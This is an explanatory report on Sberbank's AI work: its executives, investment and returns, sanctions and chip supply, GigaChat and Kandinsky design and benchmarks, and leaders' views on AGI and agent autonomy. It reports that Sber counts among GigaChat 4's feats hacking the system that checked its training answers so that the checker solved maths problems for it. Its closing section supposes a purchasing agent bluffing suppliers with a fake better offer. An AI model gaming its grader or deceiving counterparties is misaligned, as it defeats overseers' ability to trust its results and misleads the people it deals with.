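# Sberbank as an AI developer: its leaders, its models and its aims for general AI

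## Sberbank as an AI developer: owner, leaders, money and sanctions

Sberbank, which has called itself Sber since 2020, is the largest bank in Russia. It holds about a third of the country's bank assets, and the Russian state owns 50% plus one share. Its wider group has included an online cinema, food delivery and cloud storage. Sber and the internet company Yandex lead Russia's attempt to build its own AI models. Sber's best-known models are GigaChat, which answers questions and writes text, and Kandinsky, which makes images and video.

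GigaChat is a large language model, a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. The network stores what it learns as numbers called parameters, or weights. A model has open weights if its developer publishes these numbers so that anyone can run and alter it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks. Russian sources often call it "strong AI".

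Banks have a practical reason to develop AI. Lenders have to predict who will pay them back, they keep repayment records for millions of people, and a program that learns from those records can pay for itself quickly. In the second half of the 2010s, Sber's AI laboratory answered to the bank's chief risk officer, the executive responsible for bad loans. Language models came later and needed a lot more money. In November 2025, chief executive Herman Gref said that training models and experimenting with them is so expensive that only fairly large companies that have already learned to earn from AI can afford it. The Russian news agency Interfax reported his remarks in *Sberbank to increase investments in AI to 350 bln rubles in 2026* (2025).

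Renting a foreign model would be cheaper, but it is not an option for much of what Sber and the state want to do. Alexander Vedyakhin, Gref's first deputy, told Reuters that month that uploading confidential information into a foreign model "is simply prohibited" and that only Russian models should handle state data (Bryanski, *New AI club will bestow nuclear-like power on the winners*).

### Who decides what

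Gref has run the bank since November 2007. Before that he was Russia's minister of economic development and trade for seven years, and he had advised Vladimir Putin since the 1990s, when both worked in the St Petersburg city administration. The U.S. Treasury (2022) gave this career as background when it sanctioned him, and described him as a close associate of Putin. In 2023 Gref won another four-year term at the bank. He announces its AI budgets, presents its AI strategy, and has raised the supply of chips with China.

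Vedyakhin started in 1999 as a cashier in Sberbank's Volgograd branch and later managed risk at a Turkish bank that Sberbank owned. In 2015 he became chief risk officer of the whole group, which put the AI laboratory under him. He has been first deputy chairman of the executive board since 2018, and his duties include corporate lending and the sales network as well as AI. He is Sber's main voice on AI abroad, and Reuters interviewed him at length in November 2025 and June 2026. He tends to talk about AI as a risk officer would, focusing on what it costs and whether the bank will earn the money back.

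Andrey Belevtsev, senior vice-president and head of the bank's "Technological Development" block, leads engineering. He still held that post in October 2026, when he told an engineers' conference that probably every engineer at Sber now used generative AI in development, and that this change had happened in the preceding twelve months. The Nizhny Novgorod news site В городе N reported his remarks in *Андрей Белевцев* (2026). He said that writing code is only a small part of the job, and that building the software, connecting it to the bank's infrastructure and maintaining it matter as much. Sber is developing its own tools for the whole cycle.

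On 30 October 2025 Sber announced a separate unit for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) and hired Anton Frolov from VK, the Russian social media group, to head it. Frolov had worked on translation and search at Yandex and risen from technical head to chief executive of the Zen content service. He moved to VK when it acquired Zen in 2022, and was VK's chief technology officer when Sber hired him. According to Interfax's *Sberbank creating unit for developing generative AI* (2025), he is responsible for the technological foundation, meaning platforms and models.

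It is not clear how much of this came out of Belevtsev's block. Sber described the step as "the separation of this area into a separate unit", so generative AI must have sat somewhere else before, and a technology block is the obvious place. But Interfax named no previous owner and did not mention Belevtsev. A year later, Belevtsev was still saying "we" about model development. He said "we" know the gaps with the leading models and "we" have built a team that can release new versions on schedule. He may have meant Sber as a whole, but it would be a mistake to assume that Frolov now has the models and Belevtsev only the infrastructure.

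### Spending and returns

In November 2025, Gref told journalists at AI Journey, Sber's yearly AI conference, that Sber had invested just over 100 billion rubles in AI in 2024 and 150 billion in 2025. It planned to invest 350 billion in 2026, roughly $4.2 billion at the November 2026 exchange rate of about 83 rubles to the dollar. Three weeks later, at the bank's investor day, he forecast that AI would bring Sber 550 billion rubles in 2026, according to Interfax's *Sberbank expects to make 550 bln rubles from implementing AI solutions* (2025). The expected gain for 2025 was 450 billion.

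| Year | Investment in AI, billion rubles | Gain from all AI, billion rubles |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | just over 100 | no separate figure |
| 2025 | 150 | 450 (expected in December 2025) |
| 2026 | 350 (planned) | 550 (forecast) |
| 2027–2029 | not disclosed | not disclosed |

Subtracting the middle column from the right-hand one does not give a profit, because the two cover different things. Gref more or less said so: practically all of the investment goes into generative AI, while the payoff comes "from artificial intelligence as a whole". Much of that payoff has nothing to do with GigaChat. Gref listed individual offers for clients, pricing, smaller credit losses and lower costs, and added that 96% of the corporate clients who use loan services had received individual loan offers. Credit scoring and pricing are old uses of machine learning, and a bank would have them without ever training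 a language model. The 550 billion is therefore largely a return on earlier work rather than on the 350 billion, which is an investment in the hope of later returns. The size of the gain also depends on Sber's own estimate of what it would have earned without AI.

Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Interfax reported in November 2025 that Gref expected 1.4 trillion rubles of income from AI "in 2024 and 2025". With 450 billion for 2025, that would leave an implausible 950 billion for 2024. The total looks much more plausible if it covers 2024 to 2026. The investment figures conflict too. Gref's three annual figures add up to 600 billion rubles for 2024–2026, but in December 2025 Taras Skvortsov, the chief financial officer, spoke of about 600 billion over the *next* three years, including 2026. A 2026 article in the Moscow business daily Kommersant, *Сбербанк потратится на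 ИИ в необъявленных объемах*, supports Gref's version, attributing the 600 billion to the three-year strategy that was then ending.

At Sber's investor day on 12 November 2026, where the bank presented its strategy for 2027–2029, Gref said it had earned about 1.5 trillion rubles from AI in three years. He also said that generative AI was not yet paying for itself at Sber or any other company that builds it, according to the state-owned news agency Prime (*Сбербанк за три года заработал 1,5 триллиона рублей на ИИ, заявил Греф*, 2026). By his account, Sber has "absolutely" recouped its AI spending as a whole because it began using AI very early, which means that returns from older AI are covering the spending on generative AI. In December 2024 he had expected generative AI to start paying off within two to three years, with the first money in 2026 or 2027. That forecast still has a year to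 run, but he no longer sounds confident in it.

He said the balance between what AI brings in and what it costs will worsen in 2027–2029, because Sber has to raise its investment and the returns will not grow as steeply as the costs. Lenta.ru's *Греф предсказал снижение выгоды от внедрения ИИ* (2026) also gives his reason for investing anyway. He cited the president of Google as saying that investing too little would cost far more than investing too much, and said that Sber felt the same way.

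Sber's new strategy contains no figure for AI investment, as Коммерсантъ noted, though the plan for 2026 still stood at 350 billion rubles. Gref said the bank would put money into its own data centres and did not rule out buying companies in that market. The target for return on equity, the profit a bank makes on its shareholders' capital, fell from at least 22% to at least 21%. Gref also promised to give up businesses that will not turn a profit in the medium term and to keep subsidising only the strategic ones. In the first nine months of 2026, the group's non-core activities took in 419 billion rubles and cost almost 536 billion. Generative AI also loses money, but it seems to count as strategic. Its commercial use is one of the main directions of the new strategy, according to В городе N's *В день своего 185-летия Сбер представил новую Стратегию 2029* (2026), and Gref called leadership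 in AI a matter of national sovereignty, according to Haberler's *Sber, 2027-2029 stratejisinde yapay zekaya öncelik vererek öncü rol hedefliyor* (2026).

The state indirectly funds part of Sber's AI development, because spending on model training lowers the bank's profit and therefore the dividends it pays into the state budget. Sber distributes half of its net profit as dividends, and half of those go to the state as shareholder. The bank keeps the other half of its profit for strategic projects. Sber could once have sought some of the capital from Western investors, but sanctions now prevent this.

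### Sanctions on the bank and its executives

American restrictions on Sberbank began in September 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, and at first limited its access to capital markets. The United States went much further in the six weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 24 February 2022 the U.S. Treasury (2022) gave American banks 30 days to close any correspondent account they held for Sberbank. Banks use these accounts to settle payments in each other's currencies, and a bank without one in the United States has great trouble sending dollars. The Treasury gave technology as an example of the purchases for which payments would now fail. It also barred Americans from dealing in Sberbank's new shares and in new debt maturing in more than 14 days, and it put Vedyakhin on its blocking list.

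Gref was sanctioned on 24 March, and on 6 April the U.S. Treasury (2022) blocked Sberbank itself and 42 subsidiaries. Full blocking freezes the bank's assets in the United States and forbids Americans to provide it with funds, goods or services without a licence. It also applies automatically to every company in which Sberbank owns at least half. The 42 subsidiaries included Sberbank Technologies, which does systems integration and IT consulting, and several smaller software and data-processing firms, so the measure affected the group's technical businesses as well as its banking.

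The sanctions came in a slightly odd order, with the deputy, Vedyakhin, first, the chief executive, Gref, a month later and the bank last. *New Sanctions Target Russian Military Capabilities* (2022), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, gives the same three dates. The note dates from May 2022, when the U.S. Treasury added eight more Sberbank executives. The Treasury listed Gref and Vedyakhin as leaders, officials, senior executives or board members of the Russian government, without accusing either of any particular act. It evidently includes the managers of a state-controlled bank in that category.

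Britain and the European Union also imposed sanctions. Britain froze Sberbank's assets in the same week of April 2022, according to *New U.S. Sanctions Target Sberbank and Alfabank* (2022), an RMA bulletin for bank risk managers. Britain's sanctions list that spring included both Gref and Vedyakhin. The European Union, which had restricted dealings with the bank since 2014, listed Gref in April 2022 and imposed further sanctions on Sberbank in July.

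US sanctions on Sberbank are still in place. In a January 2026 update of the US sanctions list, OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, lists Sberbank with a warning of "secondary sanctions risk". This means that foreign companies and banks that do business with Sberbank may be sanctioned themselves. The entry also lists Sberbank addresses in Beijing, New Delhi and Mumbai, the kind of cities where a Russian buyer would now look for hardware.

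The US Department of Commerce runs export controls, which are separate from sanctions. Sanctions apply to people and companies, while export controls apply to goods and can still apply when the goods pass through a middleman in a third country. When the U.S. Treasury (2022) announced another round of sanctions on 30 September 2022, the Commerce Department added 57 organisations to its Entity List, which restricts exports of American goods to those organisations. It also warned organisations outside Russia that they could become subject to the controls for supporting the Russian military.

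### Chips

Together, these rules make it very hard for Sber to buy the chips that most of the world uses to train its models. Nvidia, the leading maker, is an American company and cannot legally supply a blocked bank. A foreign reseller risks breaching export controls, and a foreign bank that handles the payment risks secondary sanctions. Even if both were willing, Sber would have to pay in a currency other than the dollar. In the interview of November 2025, Vedyakhin acknowledged that Russia would struggle to match the leaders in computing power, especially because of the sanctions, and said that the gap was likely to grow.

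Sber has looked to China as the alternative. It had planned joint AI research with Chinese scientists since early 2025, and in May 2026, while Putin was visiting China, Sber's chief executive, Gref, discussed buying Chinese-made chips to run GigaChat. *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states*, a Reuters report by Bryanski and Fabrichnaya, mentions the talks but no chip type, quantity or contract. When Sber announced its generative AI unit, it promised a platform "built on Russian infrastructure", but it is unclear whether that included the chips.

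Sberbank would still have to adapt its software to the chips Gref was negotiating for, and within weeks his deputy, Vedyakhin, described such a switch as hard. In the same June 2026 article, Vedyakhin attributed much of Nvidia's success to CUDA, the software with which programmers control its chips. He said that CUDA has become the industry standard, that all existing language models work with it, and that any other chip would struggle to set a new standard. Engineers who train a model rarely program the chip directly. They use libraries of ready-made routines for the heavy arithmetic, which specialists have spent years tuning for Nvidia's hardware. To use another maker's chip, engineers have to replace those routines, rewrite the parts that were tuned by hand, and check that the model still learns as it did before. They have to repeat some of that work with every change of design.

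Vedyakhin's other answer is to use models that need fewer chips. He told Reuters that "we have reached a saturation point regarding the number of parameters" and that the next step is model compression. Engineers can compress a model by removing parameters that contribute little, storing each parameter with fewer digits, or training a small model to imitate a large one. The resulting model takes less memory and runs on fewer or weaker chips. He gave the example of credit scoring, where a model does not need to know rare dialects or recite poetry.

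This is a good example for a bank, and specialised models are probably the sensible choice for many of Sber's own tasks. The claim that size no longer matters is much weaker for AI in general. Compression mainly reduces the computing needed to run a model. Somebody still has to train the large model from which the small one is made, and a shortage of chips hurts training most. A company that cannot buy enough hardware would also have every reason to make this claim, whether or not it was true. Six months earlier, in December 2025, Sber's finance chief, Skvortsov, had sounded rather different, saying that the more the bank invests in fundamental models, the more it sees the potential of the technology.

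Vedyakhin has an argument for spending less that does not depend on sanctions. He said in November 2025 that at current levels of energy consumption, returns on AI investment are "either very distant or not visible at all", and that technology is moving so fast that excessive spending on infrastructure may never pay off. He concluded that Russia was immune to an "AI bubble" because its investment was not excessive. He has a point, since a company that has not built huge data centres cannot lose money on them. But it is hard to tell how much of Sber's restraint was a choice, because Nvidia was not allowed to sell it the best chips.

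A year later Gref agreed with the argument's premise, that generative AI does not pay for itself anywhere, but drew the opposite conclusion. He wants more investment and more data centres, even though he expects the balance to get worse. If there is a bubble, Sber will have more to lose from it in 2029 than it had in 2025. According to Lenta.ru, he said on the same day that the bank would calmly give up AI if it had to, and that it could not carry out its strategy without these investments.

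## GigaChat and Kandinsky: how the models are built and how well they perform

Sber's largest language model is GigaChat 4. The bank presented it at AI Journey on 26 November 2026, together with a smaller version and the image and video models Kandinsky 6.5, as the business daily Ведомости reported in *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026). Three days earlier, Ведомости had cited experts who estimated that the model cost 4–6 billion rubles to develop, less than 2% of Sber's planned AI investment for 2026. Either the experts counted little more than training, or most of the investment goes into other things, such as data centres.

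### From the first GigaChat to GigaChat 4

Sber began a closed test of GigaChat in April 2023. GigaChat 2 followed in March 2025. People could use its strongest versions through Sber's services but could not download them. In November 2025 Sber published the weights of a much larger model, GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview, and a small one with 10 billion parameters. Both appear in ai-sage's *GigaChat3* (2025), Sber's own list on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

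In tests where a judge picks the better of two answers, the unfinished preview of the large model averaged 43.6 points, against 59.1 for the older GigaChat 2 Max. Both figures come from *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, the description Sber published with the finished version, which scored 81.6. Much of the improvement probably came from a training stage that the preview lacked, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

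Sber's next model, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, launched on 6 July 2026 (CNews, *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, 2026), has about 40% fewer parameters than its predecessor. This fitted what Vedyakhin had said a few weeks earlier about parameter counts reaching saturation. GigaChat 4, however, is slightly larger than the 2025 model, and Sber raised the planned amount of training text from about 11 trillion to 20 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), according to Antipov (*Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*, 2026).

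| Model | Date | Total parameters, billion | Active per token, billion | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat-A3B | paper of June 2025 | 20 | 3.3 | 16.5% |
| GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | November 2025 | 702 | 36 | 5% |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | July 2026 | 432 | 28 | 6.5% |
| GigaChat 4 | November 2026 | 708 | 41 | 6% |
| GigaChat 4 37B | November 2026 | 37 | about 4 | 11% |

GigaChat 4 also uses one set of weights for both fast answers and reasoning, and the user chooses the mode for each request. Sber had earlier released a separate model for reasoning, GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning, which works through a problem before it answers. It came out on 10 September 2026, as Dexter (2026) reported in *Российский ответ на DeepSeek R1 и OpenAI o4-mini*.

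The flagship has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell it. The licence for the 37-billion-parameter version allows individuals to use it for research and as a hobby but excludes commercial use, according to Faisal (2026), in *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*. The flagship needs sixteen Nvidia H100 chips even in its compact format, so few businesses can run it. Many could run the smaller model, which needs only one, but Sber has kept the commercial rights to it.

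### Mixture of experts

An ordinary ("dense") network uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture of experts divides much of the network into small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. *GigaChat Family* (GigaChat team, 2025) describes the design of the first GigaChat models with open weights, the A3B series.

The model turns each token into a list of numbers, $x$, and passes it through 28 layers. In every layer but the first, a small component called the router scores 64 experts for that token. The layer runs only the experts with the highest scores and weights their outputs accordingly. Two further experts process every token, whatever the router does. The layer adds everything up:

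$$y = \sum_{j \in \text{shared}} E_j(x) + \sum_{i \in \text{chosen}} g_i E_i(x)$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ is the weight the router gives it. GigaChat 4 uses the same design on a larger scale, with eight experts chosen from 256 plus one shared expert.

During training, a router may send nearly all tokens to a few experts, so that the others learn nothing. The GigaChat team saw this happen, so it adjusted a penalty for uneven use and kept the first layer as an ordinary one. To check whether the experts specialise, the team recorded which ones the router chose for texts from a large public collection. It found a recognisable pattern for each of sports, cooking, biology and programming. When the team pushed the router towards the "sports" experts, the model wrote about sports.

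A network performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it uses to process a token. GigaChat-A3B uses 3.3 billion of its 20 billion parameters per token, so it performs about 6.6 billion operations, 83.5% fewer than the 40 billion it would need if it used them all. A dense model with 8 billion parameters, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, needs about 16 billion, or 2.4 times as many as GigaChat-A3B. The measured advantage was a little smaller. The team reported that training ran twice as fast as for a dense model of that kind and that answers took 40% less time. The estimates leave out the extra work of routing and moving data.

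Mixture of experts does not reduce the memory a model needs, because the router may select any expert for the next token, so all of them have to be loaded. At one byte per parameter, GigaChat 4's weights alone take up 708 gigabytes.

The team first trained the model to predict the next token on 9.5 trillion tokens, in passages of up to 8,192 tokens, then lengthened the passages to 32,000 and 128,000. Most of the material was web text, which was 64% English and 26% Russian. The team next trained the model on about 250,000 examples of tasks with good answers, including dialogues that professional trainers had annotated. The last stage used pairs of good and bad answers. The usual method rewards widening the gap in likelihood between the two, which can happen even while the good answer becomes less likely. The team found that this led to invented facts and instability, so it changed the formula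 to put more weight on making the good answer more likely.

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, is the feature most specific to Russian. The best of the team's candidates averages 4.18 Russian characters per token, compared with 3.40 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 2.04 for the older GPT-4. A Russian text therefore takes about half as many tokens as with GPT-4, so a model using this tokenizer has about half as many steps to compute.

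The small open model did well on tests of Russian facts but poorly on programming. Its improved version answered 69% of the questions in RUBQ, a test of factual knowledge in Russian, while Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 answered 37%. It scored 38% on the programming test HumanEval, compared with 85% for Qwen. The much stronger GigaChat 2 Max scored 0.670 on MERA, a broad Russian-language benchmark, between GPT-4o (0.642) and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.682). People score 0.852. MERA is not independent of GigaChat, because the benchmark's lead author, Alena Fenogenova, also coordinated the research for the GigaChat paper.

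### Linear attention

Mixture of experts reduces the computation needed for each token, but the model also has to relate the tokens to each other, and in a long text this becomes the larger problem. In ordinary attention, the network computes a query, a key and a value for each token, each a list of numbers. It compares the token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and averages their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. A text of $n$ tokens needs about $n^2/2$ comparisons, and the model has to keep all the keys and values in memory.

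Linear attention replaces this growing archive with a table of fixed size, $S$. At each token the layer writes the new key $k$ and value $v$ into the table, and then reads from it with the query $q$:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

The step costs the same for the tenth token as for the millionth. GigaChat 3.5 and GigaChat 4 use a refined version called Gated DeltaNet:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$$

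The term in brackets removes some of what the table already holds under that key before the layer writes the new value, so the layer corrects old entries instead of just adding new ones to them. The factor $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, makes old content fade.

GigaChat 4 can take in 1,048,576 tokens at once, or 2,000–2,500 pages according to Sber's press release, which the Pskov news agency ПАИ published as *Сбер представил GigaChat 4* (2026). At that length, ordinary attention makes about 550 billion comparisons each time it goes through the text, while linear attention makes about a million updates. An update takes more computation than a comparison because it involves the whole table. If the keys and values have $d$ numbers each, ordinary attention needs roughly $n^2 d$ multiplications and the simple linear kind needs $2nd^2$. With $d = 128$, a common size, linear attention needs about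 4,100 times fewer multiplications at a million tokens, but only 32 times fewer at 8,192. Sber quadrupled the window between GigaChat 3.5 and GigaChat 4, which multiplies the computation by sixteen for ordinary attention and by four for linear attention.

But a table of fixed size cannot hold every detail of a million tokens, so the model may keep the gist of a contract and lose the exact sum on page 40. Sber therefore mixes two kinds of layer. Its press release mentions only linear attention, but Faisal counts 48 linear layers and 16 with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which picks out the most relevant earlier tokens and applies ordinary attention only to those. GigaChat 3.5 already had a similar mixture. *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, Sber's description of that model, reports that the model needs about a quarter of its predecessor's memory per token for keys and values, as one would expect if three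 in four layers no longer store them.

### How much comes from DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese developer that publishes its designs as well as its weights, and its influence on GigaChat predates the sparse layers. The 2025 paper already credited DeepSeek for ideas about experts and routing. The large model of November 2025 also used DeepSeek's method of compressing keys and values. It was about the same size as DeepSeek-V3, with 702 billion parameters (36 billion active) against 671 billion (37 billion active). Sber referred people who wanted to run GigaChat 3.1 Ultra to the instructions for DeepSeek-V3, among others.

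According to the release notes for the 3.1 models, as summarised by AI-Radar, Sber trained them from scratch with its own data and computers: "This is not a DeepSeek fine-tune." The close resemblance might otherwise suggest that Sber had fine-tuned DeepSeek's model, meaning that it took the finished weights and trained them further.

The parameter counts support Sber's account. Its model has 702 billion parameters and DeepSeek's has 671 billion, while fine-tuning normally changes the values of a model's parameters but not their number. A developer can enlarge a finished model before training it further, so the counts are not proof, but the simpler explanation is that Sber copied the design and trained new weights. This is normal practice, as DeepSeek published its methods and developers everywhere use them.

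Sber's training data included about 5.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, meaning text that AI models wrote, and *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* does not name those models. If foreign models wrote much of it, GigaChat learned from them indirectly, even though it contains none of their weights.

Sber calls the architecture of GigaChat 4 its own. This is fair for the combination but less so for the parts, since researchers at MIT and Nvidia published one of them, Gated DeltaNet, in 2024. Sber's engineers had to make the parts work together. *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra Publicly Released*, the team's announcement of that model, states that the combination would not train reliably at this scale without a set of stabilising mechanisms.

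### Test results and the size of the lag

Sber compared GigaChat 4 with five rivals: DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, and Mistral Large 4 from France. On Sber's combined measure, GigaChat 4 was in the leading group and scored ten percentage points above GigaChat 3.5. The programming score of 85 comes from Sber's English-language announcement, ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026). The lower rows of the table give results on individual tests from Sber's technical report.

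| Test | GigaChat 4 | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue in Russian | 86 | Qwen 3.5: 82; GLM-5.3: 73 |
| General tasks | 87 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 87; GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.5: 82 |
| Programming, combined | 85 | not given |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 71.3 | Mistral Large 4: 77.8; GLM-5.3: 71.7; DeepSeek V4.1: 61.8 |
| HLE (very hard academic questions) | 23.9 | DeepSeek V4.1: 43.4 |
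| DeepSWE (long software projects) | 35.4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 74.3 |

All five rivals have open weights. The list has no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose closed models are the strongest in the world. Faisal points out that Sber also left out two open models, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8, so first place means first among a selection of open models.

GigaChat 4 does best at conversation in Russian and following instructions, the areas Sber has most reason to care about. It does worst on long software projects and hard academic questions, where DeepSeek's model scores about twice as high. These two results do not fit the claim in Sber's announcement that GigaChat 4 competes on equal terms in every area. The programming score of 85 must come mainly from easier tests or rescaled scores, because a simple average that includes a 35 would not easily reach 85.

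The GigaChat models have improved quickly. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to repair faults in real software, GigaChat 3.1 Ultra solved 8.6% of the tasks, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra 42.6% and GigaChat 4 80.9%. The middle figure is uncertain, because Sber gave 42.6% when it released GigaChat 3.5 Ultra but 64.7% for the same model in its report on GigaChat 4. The model's Terminal-Bench score also rose, from 13.5% to 30.3%. Perhaps Sber tested the reasoning version the second time, or used different software around the model. Either way, a change of set-up raised the SWE-bench score by 22 points, more than most of the gaps between GigaChat 4 and its rivals.

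Sber's list of GigaChat 4's feats includes hacking the system that checked its answers during training. The system then stopped checking the answers and began solving the mathematics problems for the model. Sber says none of its earlier models had done this.

In March 2026, examiners outside Sber, at the Moscow science and technology university Skoltech, asked GigaChat 500 questions. It scored 76.9% and was graded "good", the second-highest grade in the Russian system. No whole number of correct answers out of 500 gives 76.9%, so the examiners presumably awarded partial marks or weighted the questions. The grade alone does not show how GigaChat compares with other models, and the examination predates both GigaChat 3.5 and GigaChat 4.

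Sber's executives estimated their lag at six to nine months in late 2024, and at six to eight months behind China in June 2026. The second estimate fits the results of GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, which Sber was about to release. In July 2026 it averaged 60.1 across 15 tests, while DeepSeek V3.2, released seven months earlier, averaged 61.0. But Sber ran DeepSeek's model without its reasoning mode, and did not release a reasoning version of GigaChat 3.5 until September. In a headline, Dexter called that version the Russian answer to DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, which were then about 20 and 17 months old.

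A single number of months no longer describes GigaChat 4's lag well. In Russian conversation, it does not lag behind the Chinese models Sber tested, but on long software projects it is far behind them. The June 2026 estimate of six to eight months also covers only the lag behind China. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones, so Sber's lag behind the United States must be longer.

### Kandinsky

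Kandinsky is a separate family of models that GigaChat uses when a user asks for a picture. They are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to captioned pictures, and the network learns to predict what to remove, given the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the user's description. Working on every pixel would be slow, so the network works on a compressed version of the picture, and a second network turns the result back into pixels.

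To generate video, the network has to process many frames together, because a face generated separately for each frame would keep changing. This takes a lot of computation. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second and about 2,000 pixels wide has some 500 million pixels before compression, and the network has to relate distant parts of the clip to one another, much as a language model does with a long text.

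Kandinsky 6.5 extended clips to ten seconds and raised the resolution to 2K, according to ITWeb. Users can give the video model photographs of several people, objects and places to combine in one scene, and can set the first and last frames. Sber also reports much better sound, music and speech. The image model transfers facial features from photographs more accurately, writes legible text and draws simple infographics. Sber's announcement includes no comparison of Kandinsky 6.5 with rivals, although it compares GigaChat 4 with five. Both Kandinsky 6.5 models are available through the GigaChat assistant. Sber has also openly published Kandinsky SR 2.0, a companion set of models that sharpens existing images and video up to 8K.

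## What Sber's leaders say about AGI, autonomy and danger

Sber once made creating AGI a goal of its research. It does not seem to have set a date for this, and by July 2026 Vedyakhin was saying that the task was not a race for AGI.

### An early goal that faded

In December 2020, Gref said at AI Journey that Sber would open a non-profit AI institute. Its main mission would be interdisciplinary research "to create general artificial intelligence", according to the state news agency TASS in *Sberbank plans to open an international Institute of artificial intelligence in Russia* (2020). TASS also reported that Sber planned to open the institute in Moscow the following month and had invited Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the best-known neural network researchers, to be honorary director of science.

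In his preface to *Сильный ИИ* ("Strong AI"), a 2021 Russian book about AGI, Gref wrote that most existing systems were narrow and needed people to adjust and check them. To handle varied tasks as well as people do, machines would have to learn cause and effect, cope with different contexts and connect new information with what they had already learned. To achieve this, he wrote, "we" had to cross the next technological frontier, the creation of AGI. The philosopher David Dubrovsky quotes the preface in *Задача создания Общего искусственного интеллекта и проблема сознания* (2021).

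Dubrovsky also took part in expert discussions of an AGI project that Sberbank had proposed. He says the bank took the leading role in organising Russian research on AGI and paid for its own research team and computers. He wanted philosophers to have a large part in the work and argued with specialists who thought studying consciousness would only confuse matters, so he was not a neutral observer. But his account agrees with what Gref was saying in public.

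Dubrovsky justified the project by arguing that Russia was too far behind to catch up along the established lines of AI research, so it needed a breakthrough to something fundamentally new. Sber has since mostly followed those established lines. GigaChat is a large language model like those of its rivals, and much of its design comes from DeepSeek. The institute AIRI appears to have grown out of Gref's plan. Its contributions to a Russian exhibition in July 2026 included tools that turn text descriptions into 3D models, according to AI Alliance's *More Than Just a Prototype* (2026). The AI Alliance is an association of large Russian companies, including Sber, that promotes AI.

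Sber never made AGI a business target the way it did return on equity. In its strategy for the three years to 2026, presented in December 2023, Sber promised "a new generation of AI" and a company centred on people. The press release, Business Standard's *Sber Presents 2026 Development Strategy*, does not mention AGI.

Kirill Menshov, head of the bank's "Technologies" block, discussed AGI in an August 2024 interview with the banking magazine Банковское обозрение, after the interviewer brought it up. He said the world was approaching the era of strong AI, and that AI "and later AGI" would transform Sber. He described AGI as a system that understands each person's preferences and helps with everyday tasks, a modest definition that a good digital assistant would nearly meet.

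Belevtsev does not seem to have said anything about AGI in public. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he predicted systems that carry out transactions and manage physical processes with little human intervention, while people supervise at a high level (Mitchell, 2026, *Sber says AI shift is moving towards autonomous agents*). He was describing how much people will delegate, not whether a machine can do everything they can.

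AGI remains a topic for scientific papers at AI Journey, and the AI Alliance gave "elements of AGI" one of the ten chapters in its ten-year outlook, *Горизонты искусственного интеллекта* (2025). More than 270 researchers from 36 countries took part. They agreed that the definition of AGI is still unsettled and that progress will come from several lines of research converging, not from a single leap. These lines are more reliable reasoning, learning that continues after training, combinations of neural networks with explicit logic, agents and robots that learn by acting, and models of the brain. The researchers expected the fastest progress over the next three to five years in agents and continuous learning. The chapter gives no date for AGI. Because it is an agenda for a whole field, it does not commit Sber to building anything.

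Gref came closest to a forecast on 23 September 2026 at Sber's technology conference, GigaConf, where he said he expected developers to declare their next models to be AGI, according to В городе N, citing TASS. He also called it "a big question" whether anyone could build a system equal to the human brain in efficiency and abilities, Prime reported. The two remarks are consistent if he thinks developers will soon use the label AGI whether or not the models qualify. He may also have been thinking partly of energy, since the brain runs on about 20 watts and a machine could match its abilities while using far more.

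He was more interested in how closely people and AI can work together. He thought the "colossal breakthrough" would come when a person could use everything AI offers as a natural part of complex thinking. He ruled this out for the end of the 2020s and expected it between the 2030s and the 2040s. He gave no other dates, including for AGI.

### "Controlled autonomy"

Vedyakhin had played down AGI more directly two months earlier, in an interview with the Chinese outlet GeekPark at the Shanghai conference, which appears in AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2026). He said that the AI Alliance talks about "controlled autonomy" because the consequences of mistakes in healthcare or complex production chains are too serious. He also said that models currently "lack the ability to set their own goals", so the task is to create practical AI rather than race for AGI. In his view, agents will be ready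 for critical infrastructure only once developers have collected statistics on their reliability in routine tasks. According to the AI Alliance's other account, people keep final control over strategic decisions and agents take over routine work.

The claim about goals is true in the sense that when a bank tells its agent to assess a loan application, the agent does not choose a different goal. The book with Gref's preface had used the same test in 2021. According to the book, no existing system was autonomous, because each needed a person to start and stop it, maintain it and set its goals.

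But an agent that plans many steps has to choose intermediate goals. Suppose a company tells its agent to buy steel as cheaply as possible by Friday. The agent has to decide which suppliers to approach, what to concede and whether to hint at a better offer that does not exist. If it bluffs, nobody at the company will have chosen that. Vedyakhin said in the same interview that AI already negotiates with suppliers on its own and completes some purchases. Sber's GigaNetwork also lets agents from different companies negotiate and close deals with each other, so there may be no person on either side.

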